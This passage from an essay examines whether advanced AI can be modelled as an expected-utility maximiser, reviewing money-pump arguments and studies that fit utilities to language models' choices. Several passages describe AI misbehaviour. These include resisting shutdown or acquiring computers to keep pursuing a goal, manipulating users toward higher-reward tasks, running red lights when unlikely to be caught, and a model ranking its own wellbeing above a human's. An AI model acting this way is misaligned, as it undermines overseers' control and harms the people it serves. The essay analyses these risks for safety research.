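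Eve works out that she will accept the offer if he makes it, because the gamble will then be worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, against 1 for the million. So if she doesn't pay, she in effect holds the second lottery, which she values at 0.9901. If the $1,000 lowers the utility of her million by 0.001, paying leaves her with 0.999. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the full million by refusing the swap. Someone who would keep the million at that stage is open to a similar trick, in which she starts with the fourth lottery and pays not to be offered a certain million after a low number.

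Buchak replies to this sort of argument that Eve can't secure the full million at the start, because she can't make her later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson answers that only her own preferences stop her from getting it. He is right, but that doesn't show which of her preferences is at fault. Tickets 12 to 100 no longer matter to her once the draw has eliminated them, but it doesn't follow that they shouldn't matter beforehand, when they are most of what makes the second lottery fairly safe. The pump shows that an agent who judges a risk as a whole, and then judges it afresh at each stage, will sometimes pay to avoid her own later choices. That is a real cost, but someone who faces Allais's choices once, with no offers to follow, doesn't bear it.

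### Idealisations that remain

Even if every money pump worked, an agent that avoided them all would need abilities that nobody has. Completeness is the least demanding of these idealisations. Gustafsson points out that Eve needn't have compared every pair of options in advance. She only needs a way to reach an answer when asked, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer. But Eve has already compared the nurse and the orchestra, and she still has no answer.

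Probability theory has a stronger requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience: an agent with coherent probabilities must be certain of every truth of logic and mathematics. Savage remarked that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with his theory. Suppose a stranger offers Eve a bet, at equal stakes, that the ten-thousandth digit is even. The ideal agent gives this a probability of 0 or 1. Eve gives it a half, which seems sensible, but if the stranger has looked the digit up and found it odd, she is certain to lose if she accepts.

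This loss doesn't clearly show that Eve is irrational. Gustafsson doesn't count it as irrational to lose to someone who knows more than you do, which is why he lets his agents know the whole series of trades in advance. The stranger knows more than Eve in the ordinary sense, but everything he knows follows from mathematics she already accepts, so on a strict view he has no extra information.

The ideal agent also calculates without using any time or resources. Ortega and colleagues describe it as checking every available option and keeping the best, which is infeasible when there are too many options. They note that efficient methods can find the best policy when an agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. There is no efficient method for finding exactly the best policy when the agent doesn't know this or can't observe everything that matters.

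Savage reduced the burden by letting the agent consider only a small part of the world. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken strictly, his theory follows the first and requires a person to choose a policy for her whole life in view of everything that might happen. He thought this absurd and said that nobody could plan even a picnic that way, so he proposed applying the theory to what he called small worlds. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has only two states, the sixth egg being good or rotten, and three acts.

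A small world is an abstraction, and like Mill's it is safe only if what it leaves out doesn't change the answer. Eve's bets on rain implied a probability of 0.3 when we left out the taxi she needs in wet weather, but 0.18 when we included it. Savage knew that a small world could yield different probabilities from the larger one containing it. He had no rule for choosing small worlds, and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

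### Whether the standard can guide limited agents

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that economists replace the ideal of economic man with an agent that has only the information and computing power that people have. Such an agent sets a level that would be good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing.

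Suppose Eve wants a lamp, and a market has a million stalls with one lamp each. Each lamp's value to her is equally likely to be anything from nothing to 100 pence, and each visit to a stall takes time she values at a penny. Visiting every stall would get her a lamp worth almost 100 pence but use £10,000 worth of time. If she instead takes the first lamp worth at least 86 pence, she will visit about seven stalls on average and get a lamp worth about 93 pence, which leaves her about 86 pence ahead. She would do just as well this way with ten million stalls. Ortega and colleagues found the same in a simulation with a million options, where the length of the search depended on how demanding the agent was and not on the number of options, provided that good ones were equally common.

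A defender of expected utility can point out that 86 pence is itself the solution to an expected utility problem, once we count the time and effort of searching. But solving that problem takes effort too. If Eve must first work out how much effort to spend on setting her aspiration level, that calculation also takes effort, and the regress never ends. Simon's agents avoid it by raising their aspirations when good options come easily and lowering them when they don't. This takes no calculation, though only experience can show how well it works in a given market.

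The more usual defence is that the ideal is a benchmark to approach. A wheelwright can tell which of two wheels is rounder even though nobody can make a perfectly round one. Many program designers think this way, and Ortega and colleagues contrast them with researchers who include limits on time, memory and computation in the problem from the start. The benchmark is useful for comparing rules. If Eve always visited nine stalls and bought the best lamp she had seen, she would be about 81 pence ahead on average, and no other fixed number of stalls would do better. An outsider can therefore tell her that stopping at 86 pence is the better rule, and she can follow it without knowing why it is better.

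It doesn't follow that she should do whatever an ideal agent would do. A chess master may give up her queen because she sees a forced win in twelve moves. A beginner who copies the sacrifice makes the ideal move but will probably lose, because he can't find the eleven moves that follow. A person with several limitations can make things worse by correcting only one of them, so it is more useful to ask which rule works best for someone who has them all.

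The size of a loss then matters, because Tom has limited time to think. His cycle costs him 3 pence on the rare day when he meets that waiter, so he would do better to spend an afternoon checking his preferences between mortgages. Gustafsson counts any payment, however small, as a sign that something is wrong with Tom's preferences, which is reasonable when the question is whether they are ideally rational.

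## Deciding whether to model an advanced AI as a utility maximiser

Engineers can choose how a machine makes its decisions, which economists cannot do for people. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which it calls *machina economicus*. If the researchers succeed, a thinly specified model of an agent could describe some machines better than it describes people.

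Parkes, interviewed in *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory* (Burrows, 2015), gave online advertising as an example. Trading programs bid for advertising space, and economists know how to design markets in which each bidder does best by revealing what it really wants. In the simplest auction of this kind, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a space is worth 50 pence to an advertiser and the best rival bid is 40 pence, the advertiser can bid 50 pence and pay 40. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and might lose the space, and a higher bid would change the outcome only if the advertiser had to pay more than 50 pence. A person might still bid low out of habit, but someone can write a program that bids the full 50 pence.

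Parkes thought perfect rationality would almost surely remain out of reach for machines in many complex settings, so *machina economicus* might need economic theories of its own. Researchers had recently solved a restricted two-player form of poker, but only after decades of work. Unlimited calculation is therefore an idealisation for machines too, though it is often closer to the truth for them than for people.

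Parkes also warned that a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible might run red lights when it was unlikely to get caught. A human driver will still respect the law if an economist leaves that respect out of a description of the driver, but a car may lack it if an engineer leaves it out of the car's objective.

### Hanson's stark agents and Yudkowsky's objection

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about economic agents and AI in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts, which mainly discuss whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson filled his analyses with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", except that they were more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. He wanted to know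 what would happen once someone opened the boxes and changed how the minds inside worked.

Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, found this odd, because critics usually complain that economists' agents aren't human enough. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume agents that live forever, know everything, make no mistakes, have stable and selfish desires and keep every bargain. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are people or AIs. He accepted that such models leave out nearly everything and contain falsehoods. He cared about which omissions and falsehoods would be most misleading in a given context.

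Both complaints can be right, because an economist can describe an agent's motives thinly and still put the agent in a very human world. In that world the number of agents changes slowly, nobody can redesign himself, and the police are stronger than any one citizen. Hanson suggested relaxing such assumptions by supposing that AIs might copy themselves, keep backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds or reveal their inner workings to show that they are honest.

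Copying is fairly easy to add to an economic model. Suppose an AI worker costs £2 an hour to run and earns £10. Every owner gains by running more copies until the extra work brings the wage down to about £2. An economist who left copying out would get wages badly wrong, but he can add it and keep the rest of the model. Mill did much the same when he added the principle of population to his account of wages.

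It is harder to allow for agents that improve themselves. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should do better. Yudkowsky answered that much depends on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further, which he thought helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An economist can treat an agent's abilities as fixed if this loop is slow, but would be seriously wrong to do so if it is fast, and the loop's speed can't be inferred from the thin model of the agent.

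Yudkowsky also thought that an economy of genuinely selfish people would collapse, or at least need vastly more policing to enforce bargains, while Hanson thought it would need only somewhat more. A commenter on the post doubted that people could rely on their existing property rights to survive among superintelligent agents with unknown motives. This seems the more serious worry, because someone has to be strong enough to do the policing. In James Mill's account, rulers plundered their subjects because they wanted wealth and nobody could stop them. A model in which all bargains hold leaves out the possibility that nobody can stop an agent from taking what it wants.

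### The argument from exploitation

Hanson chose his agents' motives, as Mill had. Other writers have tried to predict how an advanced AI will behave while assuming almost nothing about its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. In one of Omohundro's examples, which Arbital repeats, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis in a circle. A capable AI would presumably not behave like this.

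Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version of the argument, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which Bales means AI whose abilities are at least roughly comparable to people's across scientific, economic, political and other intellectual work. The argument has three premises:

- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
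- Avoidance: AGI will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

If the first two premises are true, AGI will satisfy the axioms, and the representation theorem implies that it will behave as if it maximised expected utility. An as-if model is enough for prediction, so Bales doesn't need to claim that AGI calculates utilities. The third premise would make the conclusion useful. He rejects all three premises, at least as they stand.

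### Whether every axiom has a money pump behind it

Bales's main objection to the exploitability premise concerns continuity, the axiom that requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of the worst outcome for a chance of the best one. He adapts an argument from Gustafsson to show that an agent who violates continuity will behave strangely but need not suffer a sure loss.

Suppose an AI manages a hospital's budget and patient records. It most wants to keep both the records and the full budget, but it would rather lose £1 for certain than run any risk, however small, of losing the records. Since it would rather lose a penny than £1, it will also pay a penny to remove a risk of one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a trillion. By contrast, an AI that maximised expected utility, and treated losing the records as equivalent to losing £10 million, would not pay a penny to remove a risk smaller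 than one in a billion.

Paying a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk may be foolish, but it isn't a money pump, because the AI gets something in return. It is also unclear whether anyone could exploit such an agent. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100. Bales answers that the AI would have to consider whether it had a better use for the £100, especially as the swindler might be lying.

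One could repair the argument by claiming that AGI will avoid these penny payments too, but Bales sees no reason to expect that. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. One could also drop continuity, since some representation theorems don't require it, though these may be less useful for predicting what the agent will do. Finally, one could keep continuity as a simplification in the narrow sense, because it makes the model easier to handle. The assumption will often do no harm, but it is false of an AI with an absolute prohibition, and the modeller will wrongly predict that such an AI stops paying to avoid a risk when the risk becomes tiny.

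Completeness is also in doubt. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes the common claim that mathematicians have proved that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. It points out that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes nearest to supporting the claim. It implies that an agent is maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does better than the agent's in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

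Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who ruled out cyclic preferences and thought this showed that the agent can rank all its options. Eve's preferences contain no cycle, yet she can't rank nursing against the orchestra. Her policy of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down still protects her.

Thornley proves that an agent who follows this policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own choices. Suppose an AI has turned down A, and the policy now forbids B because B is worse than A. That leaves only C, which the AI likes even less than B. Because its preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. The AI would have foreseen that turning down A left it only worse options, so it would have kept A and never faced this choice.

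Gustafsson would say that the AI has no good reason to refuse B once A is gone. That objection is weaker here than it was against Eve, because we want to know what a machine will do, and an engineer can program the policy in. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. He may be partly right, since anyone who watched the AI through one series of offers could probably fit a utility function to its choices. But in the next series the AI might choose differently between the same options, and the fitted function would then predict the wrong choice. Completeness is therefore an idealisation, because the AI may have no settled preference between some options.

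### Whether an advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The argument for the avoidance premise is that developers will work hard to make AGI capable. They will keep the systems that work well and discard the others, and they will probably use AI to improve AI. If exploitability makes a system less capable, these pressures should remove it. Bales accepts that they will reduce AGI's exploitability but doubts that they will eliminate it.

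He begins with arguments he admits are rough. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one in Ann, Bob and Carol's bakery. Either nobody exploits these cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Intelligence may even make consistency harder, because a creature that notices more differences between options has more preferences to keep consistent. Psychologists have found that people violate the axioms in various ways, while many animals come close to satisfying them.

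Bales then considers the benefits and drawbacks of being consistent. A quirk in an AI's preferences does the AI no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. If the quirk concerns a rare mineral, for example, that person needs some of the mineral. An opponent who had obtained the AI's code might find such quirks more easily. But he could also lie to the AI, threaten it or trade on better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against any of these. Omohundro's traveller wastes his fares without anyone cheating him. Bales grants that this can happen, but thinks it gives an AI reason to avoid only the losing sequences that are likely to arise by themselves.

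Making an AI maximise expected utility takes more resources than it seems to. Developers could have spent the same effort teaching the AI about the stock market, for example. It also takes a lot of computation. An AI that describes the world by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states to consider, and one that uses 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. It can use fewer features, but then it misses details that may matter. An AI that only behaves as if it maximised expected utility has the same difficulty, because something in it must still find the right choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that agents can maximise certain simple kinds of utility function in a reasonable time, but that for a large class of others they can't even make choices that comply with the axioms without giving up exact maximisation.

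The last drawback Bales describes arises if AIs design their successors. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see its successor as paying for something worse, and it has a reason not to make its successor consistent in that way.

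Arbital acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine is much cleverer than we are, any remaining incoherence in its behaviour will be too subtle for us to notice, so it may make sense for us to treat it as coherent. This is a good reason not to count on a powerful AI making obvious mistakes, but it helps less with predicting what the AI will do. A novice who can't see a grandmaster's errors can safely predict that she will beat him, but not what her next move will be. He can predict the result because he knows that she wants to win, whereas we can't learn what the AI wants from this argument.

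Bales proposes a weaker premise, that AGI will come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious danger. The model is then an approximation, so it must meet Gibbard and Varian's condition that a small error in the assumptions leads to only a small error in the conclusion. It may not meet that condition, because an AI might be consistent in a million ordinary purchases and inconsistent only about whether to let its operators switch it off, which could be the choice people most want to predict.

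### What the bare model predicts

Even if AGI satisfied all the axioms, we might learn very little. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the first premise holds because an agent may simply rate its actual history above every other.

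Shah has also tested the argument by imagining an AI that could predict everything exactly. It would face no lotteries, so the axioms would require little more than that it rank outcomes consistently. People who worry about advanced AI would worry just as much about this one, so their concern must be which outcomes it ranks highly, and the axioms don't restrict that.

The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes an AI as goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely. She claims that there is a force towards such behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that the axioms require it, and similar to Bales's view that developers will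 push AGI towards consistency.

A defender can also appeal to training. Suppose developers train a program to trade fruit and score it by what it has at the end of the day. One version pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a second penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third penny to get the apple back. It scores worse than a version that keeps its apple and its pennies, so training will tend to get rid of it. This holds even though some peculiar utility function would rate the circular trades highest, because the developers don't use that function to score the program.

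This is a good answer wherever developers do reward results. But the prediction then depends on a fact about training, and the axioms alone do not support it. If developers instead scored a program on whether it filled in each line of a form according to the rules, the scoring would not favour plans for changing the world beyond the form.

Bales similarly concludes that we can't predict anything about an AGI's behaviour without restricting the utility functions and beliefs it might have. We might do this by assuming that developers will build it with descendants of present techniques and studying those techniques, or by arguing that capable systems tend to have fairly simple goals. Either way, we need to know a good deal about the AI before the model is useful, whereas the argument had seemed attractive because it required so little knowledge of the AI.

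He gives the example of an AI that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever anyone plays it. The danger comes from how broad this goal is. No number of wins is ever enough, so the AI has a reason to keep running and to acquire computers to play on. An AI that gains one unit only for winning this afternoon's game is equally consistent, but it has hardly any reason to care what happens after the game.

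The bare model is therefore an abstraction from the AI's goals. It omits them without misrepresenting them, but they are what we most need to know. Bales considers whether researchers should drop the mathematics and study which goals AI systems are likely to acquire. He sees some merit in the suggestion but thinks researchers can do both.

### Models of limited machines

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that traditional models separate the agent cleanly from its environment, as if it acted from outside. These models assume that the agent knows how its actions lead to results, can model its environment in every detail and doesn't have to reason about its own parts.

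A modeller can usually omit the computer that a chess program runs on without doing harm, because the computer isn't on the board. But the assumption that an agent has a complete model of the world is false for any agent that is part of that world, since the model has to fit inside one part of it. The difference between an omission and a false assumption becomes important when an AI can copy itself, change its own program or affect whether someone switches it off, because these events in the world also happen to the agent.

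Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed the limits on computation in 1995 with an idea they called bounded optimality. They compared whole programs instead of asking whether each decision is the best possible. Let *V*(*l*) be the average utility that a program *l* achieves on a particular machine in a particular environment. The program is bounded optimal if *V*(*l*) is at least as large as *V*(*l*′) for every other program *l*′ that the machine can run.

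Suppose a conveyor belt brings a sorting robot one parcel a second. One program always sorts a parcel correctly but takes ten seconds, so it sorts only 360 of the 3,600 parcels that arrive in an hour. Another takes one second and is right 95 per cent of the time, so it sorts 3,420 correctly. The second program is better, although it makes mistakes that an ideal agent would not. On a machine 20 times faster, the first program would take half a second per parcel and sort all 3,600 correctly, which would make it the better one. Because the best program is usually hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

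This approach drops the false assumption that thinking takes no time or computing power. It also treats the utility function as someone's measure of the program, so the program doesn't need consistent preferences of its own. But the modeller has to specify the machine and its surroundings, which nobody can yet do for a future AGI. The modeller also assumes that the developers will find the best program, and they may not, even if one exists.

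### Several models side by side

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list four other ways to analyse advanced AI.

| Kind of analysis | What it starts from | An example they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | How developers train the system and which algorithms it uses | Whether training is likely to produce deceptive behaviour |
| Economic | What will be competitive | AI services may spread more than AI agents |
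| Evolutionary | What will survive and multiply | Whether AI systems will displace human control of the economy |
| Resource-rational | What a system can compute with limited resources | Whether imitation could produce human-like AI |

Mechanistic analysis gives the most detail but may become useless if developers change their methods. Economists and evolutionary theorists can avoid this problem because they ask which systems will sell or spread, however those systems work inside. Expected utility was originally appealing for the same reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers have largely neglected resource-rational analysis of AI.

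Bales, too, recommends using several models, including expected utility, looser ideas of goal-directedness and game theory. Game theory is needed because, as Parkes pointed out, an AI's best action often depends on what other AIs do. Morgan and Knuuttila warned that economists' models often agree only because they are versions of one another. Studies of training and studies of markets start from different facts, so if both suggested that AI systems would try to acquire resources, that would be better evidence than agreement between two versions of expected utility theory. Bales still expects all such models to miss important things and some to mislead.

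### Building an AI that the model does not fit

If an AI doesn't have to maximise expected utility, developers can decide whether they want one that does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building some systems to be consistent only within a task. They wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools, which work on one problem and then stop. But companies also wanted general assistants that understand a lot about the world and keep working from one task to the next.

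Rewarding such an assistant separately for each task doesn't make it a tool. Suppose it earns 9 points for answering a trivia question and 4 for completing a tax return, and tries to maximise its total. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask trivia questions instead of doing his taxes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making the assistant's preferences deliberately incomplete, following work by Thornley on AI systems that don't resist being switched off. The assistant would rank different ways of answering ten trivia questions, and different ways of completing ten tax returns, but would have no preference between a day of trivia questions and a day of tax returns. It would try to do each task well without any steady tendency to influence which task it got. It might still influence the user by accident, since an agent with no preference between two outcomes also has no reason to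 avoid causing either.

An economist who modelled this assistant as maximising a single utility function would add a ranking that its designers deliberately left out, and might wrongly predict that it would manipulate its user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that incomplete preferences are the only way to make an AI safe, and they say it is still unclear how to engineer them at scale.

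## Checking the model against present language models

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, let researchers test some of the claims in this debate. A researcher can ask a model to choose between the same two outcomes a hundred times, rewording the question and reversing the options, whereas a person would get bored or remember her earlier answers. Researchers assessed the economic rationality of language models in 2024, for example with the STEER benchmark, but the models they tested are now long out of date.

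### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Researchers usually write a list of outcomes and make the model choose between two at a time. They ask about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then calculate how often the model chose one option over the other, such as a kayak over $10 in 84 per cent of answers.

They then look for utilities that would produce those percentages. One common method treats each outcome's utility as varying randomly from one answer to the next. If outcome *x* has an average utility of *μₓ* and a variance of *σₓ*², the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

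Suppose the model also chooses a horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, average utilities of 0 for the $10, 1 for the kayak and 2 for the horse fit both results, because Φ(1) is 0.84. The model should then choose the horse over the $10, a pair we did not use in the fit, about 98 per cent of the time, because Φ(2) is 0.98. If it usually takes the $10 instead, its preferences form a cycle and no utilities will fit all three results.

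Researchers leave some pairs of outcomes out of the fitting and count how often the fitted utilities predict the language model's usual choice between them. Random guessing would be right half the time. A high score is less impressive if many of the pairs are easy, since any sensible ranking puts receiving a kayak above an asteroid devastating the Earth. Such a score supports treating the language model as if it maximised utility when it chooses among the listed outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model compares utilities when it answers.

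### The *Utility Engineering* study

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

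Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes. This held roughly even when the models had to judge the odds themselves, as with an election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the item with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

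Their most disturbing results concern the relative value of human lives. They fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a country with the formula *a* ln *N* + *b*, then used it to calculate how many people from one country were worth one from another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

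These exchange rates support the direction of a preference better than its size, because the formula uses a logarithm and a small change in the fitted values can change the rate a lot. Suppose *a* is 0.25 for both countries. A rate of ten to one then needs a gap of only 0.58 between the two values of *b*, on a scale where the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. If a change of wording halved that gap, the rate would fall to about three to one.

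Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. They take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. The result shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but testing whether a model uses that information to choose would require altering the activity and seeing whether the choices changed accordingly.

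### Forced choices and indifference

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticises the study for making models choose without letting them express neutrality. The paper compared answers with and without a neutral option, and found that a model's apparent preferences between countries depended on the format. A scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries. The paper concludes that such answers largely result from how researchers ask the questions.

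Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the models still had to pick one of two options every time. The correlation can also stay high when the ranking of two countries reverses, because it is calculated across outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids.

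When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to pick whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference. They average the results over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks A is counted as choosing each outcome 50 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predict other choices better after this correction.

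That supports the correction, but the model may be unable to rank the two outcomes, just as Eve couldn't rank nursing against the orchestra. She would also split evenly if forced to choose, and the fit would give the two posts equal utility. Researchers could distinguish the cases by slightly improving one outcome and asking again. If the model still picked A in both orders, that would suggest incomplete preferences more than indifference.

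### Newer tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found few cycles when models chose between investments. Their measure of transitivity ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1. However, all but one of the open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, favoured the first option to some degree. The models also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not change how someone chooses between the original two. The guest who took the medium slice of cake only when there was a large one violated the same condition. Tests that offer only two options at a time can't detect such violations.

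Models are less consistent about moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports how five models chose between moral principles in 12 sets of short stories, which varied in how serious the situation was and in the order of the options. A single ranking of the principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets.

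In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether random noise around one ranking could explain such failures. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life and which person a runaway car should hit.

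The test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 84 per cent of the time and B over C 63 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 84 per cent of the time. The models broke this condition too often to be due to chance, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

This counts against a single ranking with equal noise in every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Their formula then gives the 84 per cent above for A over B and the 63 per cent for B over C, but only 75 per cent for A over C, even though the three outcomes have a single ranking. A cycle is harder to reconcile with a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than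 an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent. If each answer came from one of the bakery partners, Ann, Bob or Carol, picked at random, the answers would form the same cycle as their votes, and the preferred option in each pair would win two-thirds of the time. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. They say that the models only behave as if they had several rankings.

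A model's several rankings can reflect confusion about a fact rather than several sets of values, as when DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough on cities, half-lives and the runaway car, but jokes required a mixture.

Inconsistency can also matter when a model judges someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgements such as how much a person would pay for a flight, a hotel or an apartment. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. An assistant that uses such answers to book a flight may therefore choose a different one if it asks the same model slightly different questions.

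### Choices under risk

Losses seem to affect language models' choices less than they affect people's. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that nine models' choices largely followed the average payoff of each gamble, with some systematic departures. Prospect theory best described the choices of eight of them. In this account of human choice, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities.

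Prospect theory includes a number for loss aversion, usually estimated at 2.25 for people. At that value, losing £10 feels as bad as gaining £22.50 feels good, so, other things being equal, a person turns down an even chance of winning £20 or losing £10. The estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and at any of those values a model would accept the bet. In this respect, a thin agent that just compares average payoffs describes the models better than it describes people. The good fit of prospect theory doesn't show that models share the human feelings that inspired it.

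A bad choice under risk may come from a false belief or an unwanted preference and, as with Eve's bets on rain, it may be impossible to tell which from the choice alone. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask models for their beliefs separately and then estimate their utilities. The models still fell short of maximising expected utility. The method also assumes that models base their choices on the beliefs they state.

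### Choosing a task and doing it well

In most of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences for the model. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models state with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and called those decisions revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scenarios were still hypothetical.

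Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models start or complete the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a job and one twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. For jobs with the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. This resembles Mill's dislike of labour, except that it depends on the kind of work. Output length is only a stand-in for effort, and we don't know that a longer answer is any burden to a model.

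In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time. Nearly all their favourites were questions that Wang and colleagues had constructed from what models write when they can write anything, which is mostly abstract reflection. Those questions may also have been better written than the real ones from the website Quora, and models generally preferred well-written questions.

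More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). This matches what Mazeika and colleagues found for hypothetical choices and fits the view that training pushes AI towards consistency. In a third experiment, with professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured one position, and this could easily be chance.

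Choosing a task is still different from working harder for a preferred outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the work won a competition. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other language models judged the work in pairs without knowing which outcome was at stake.

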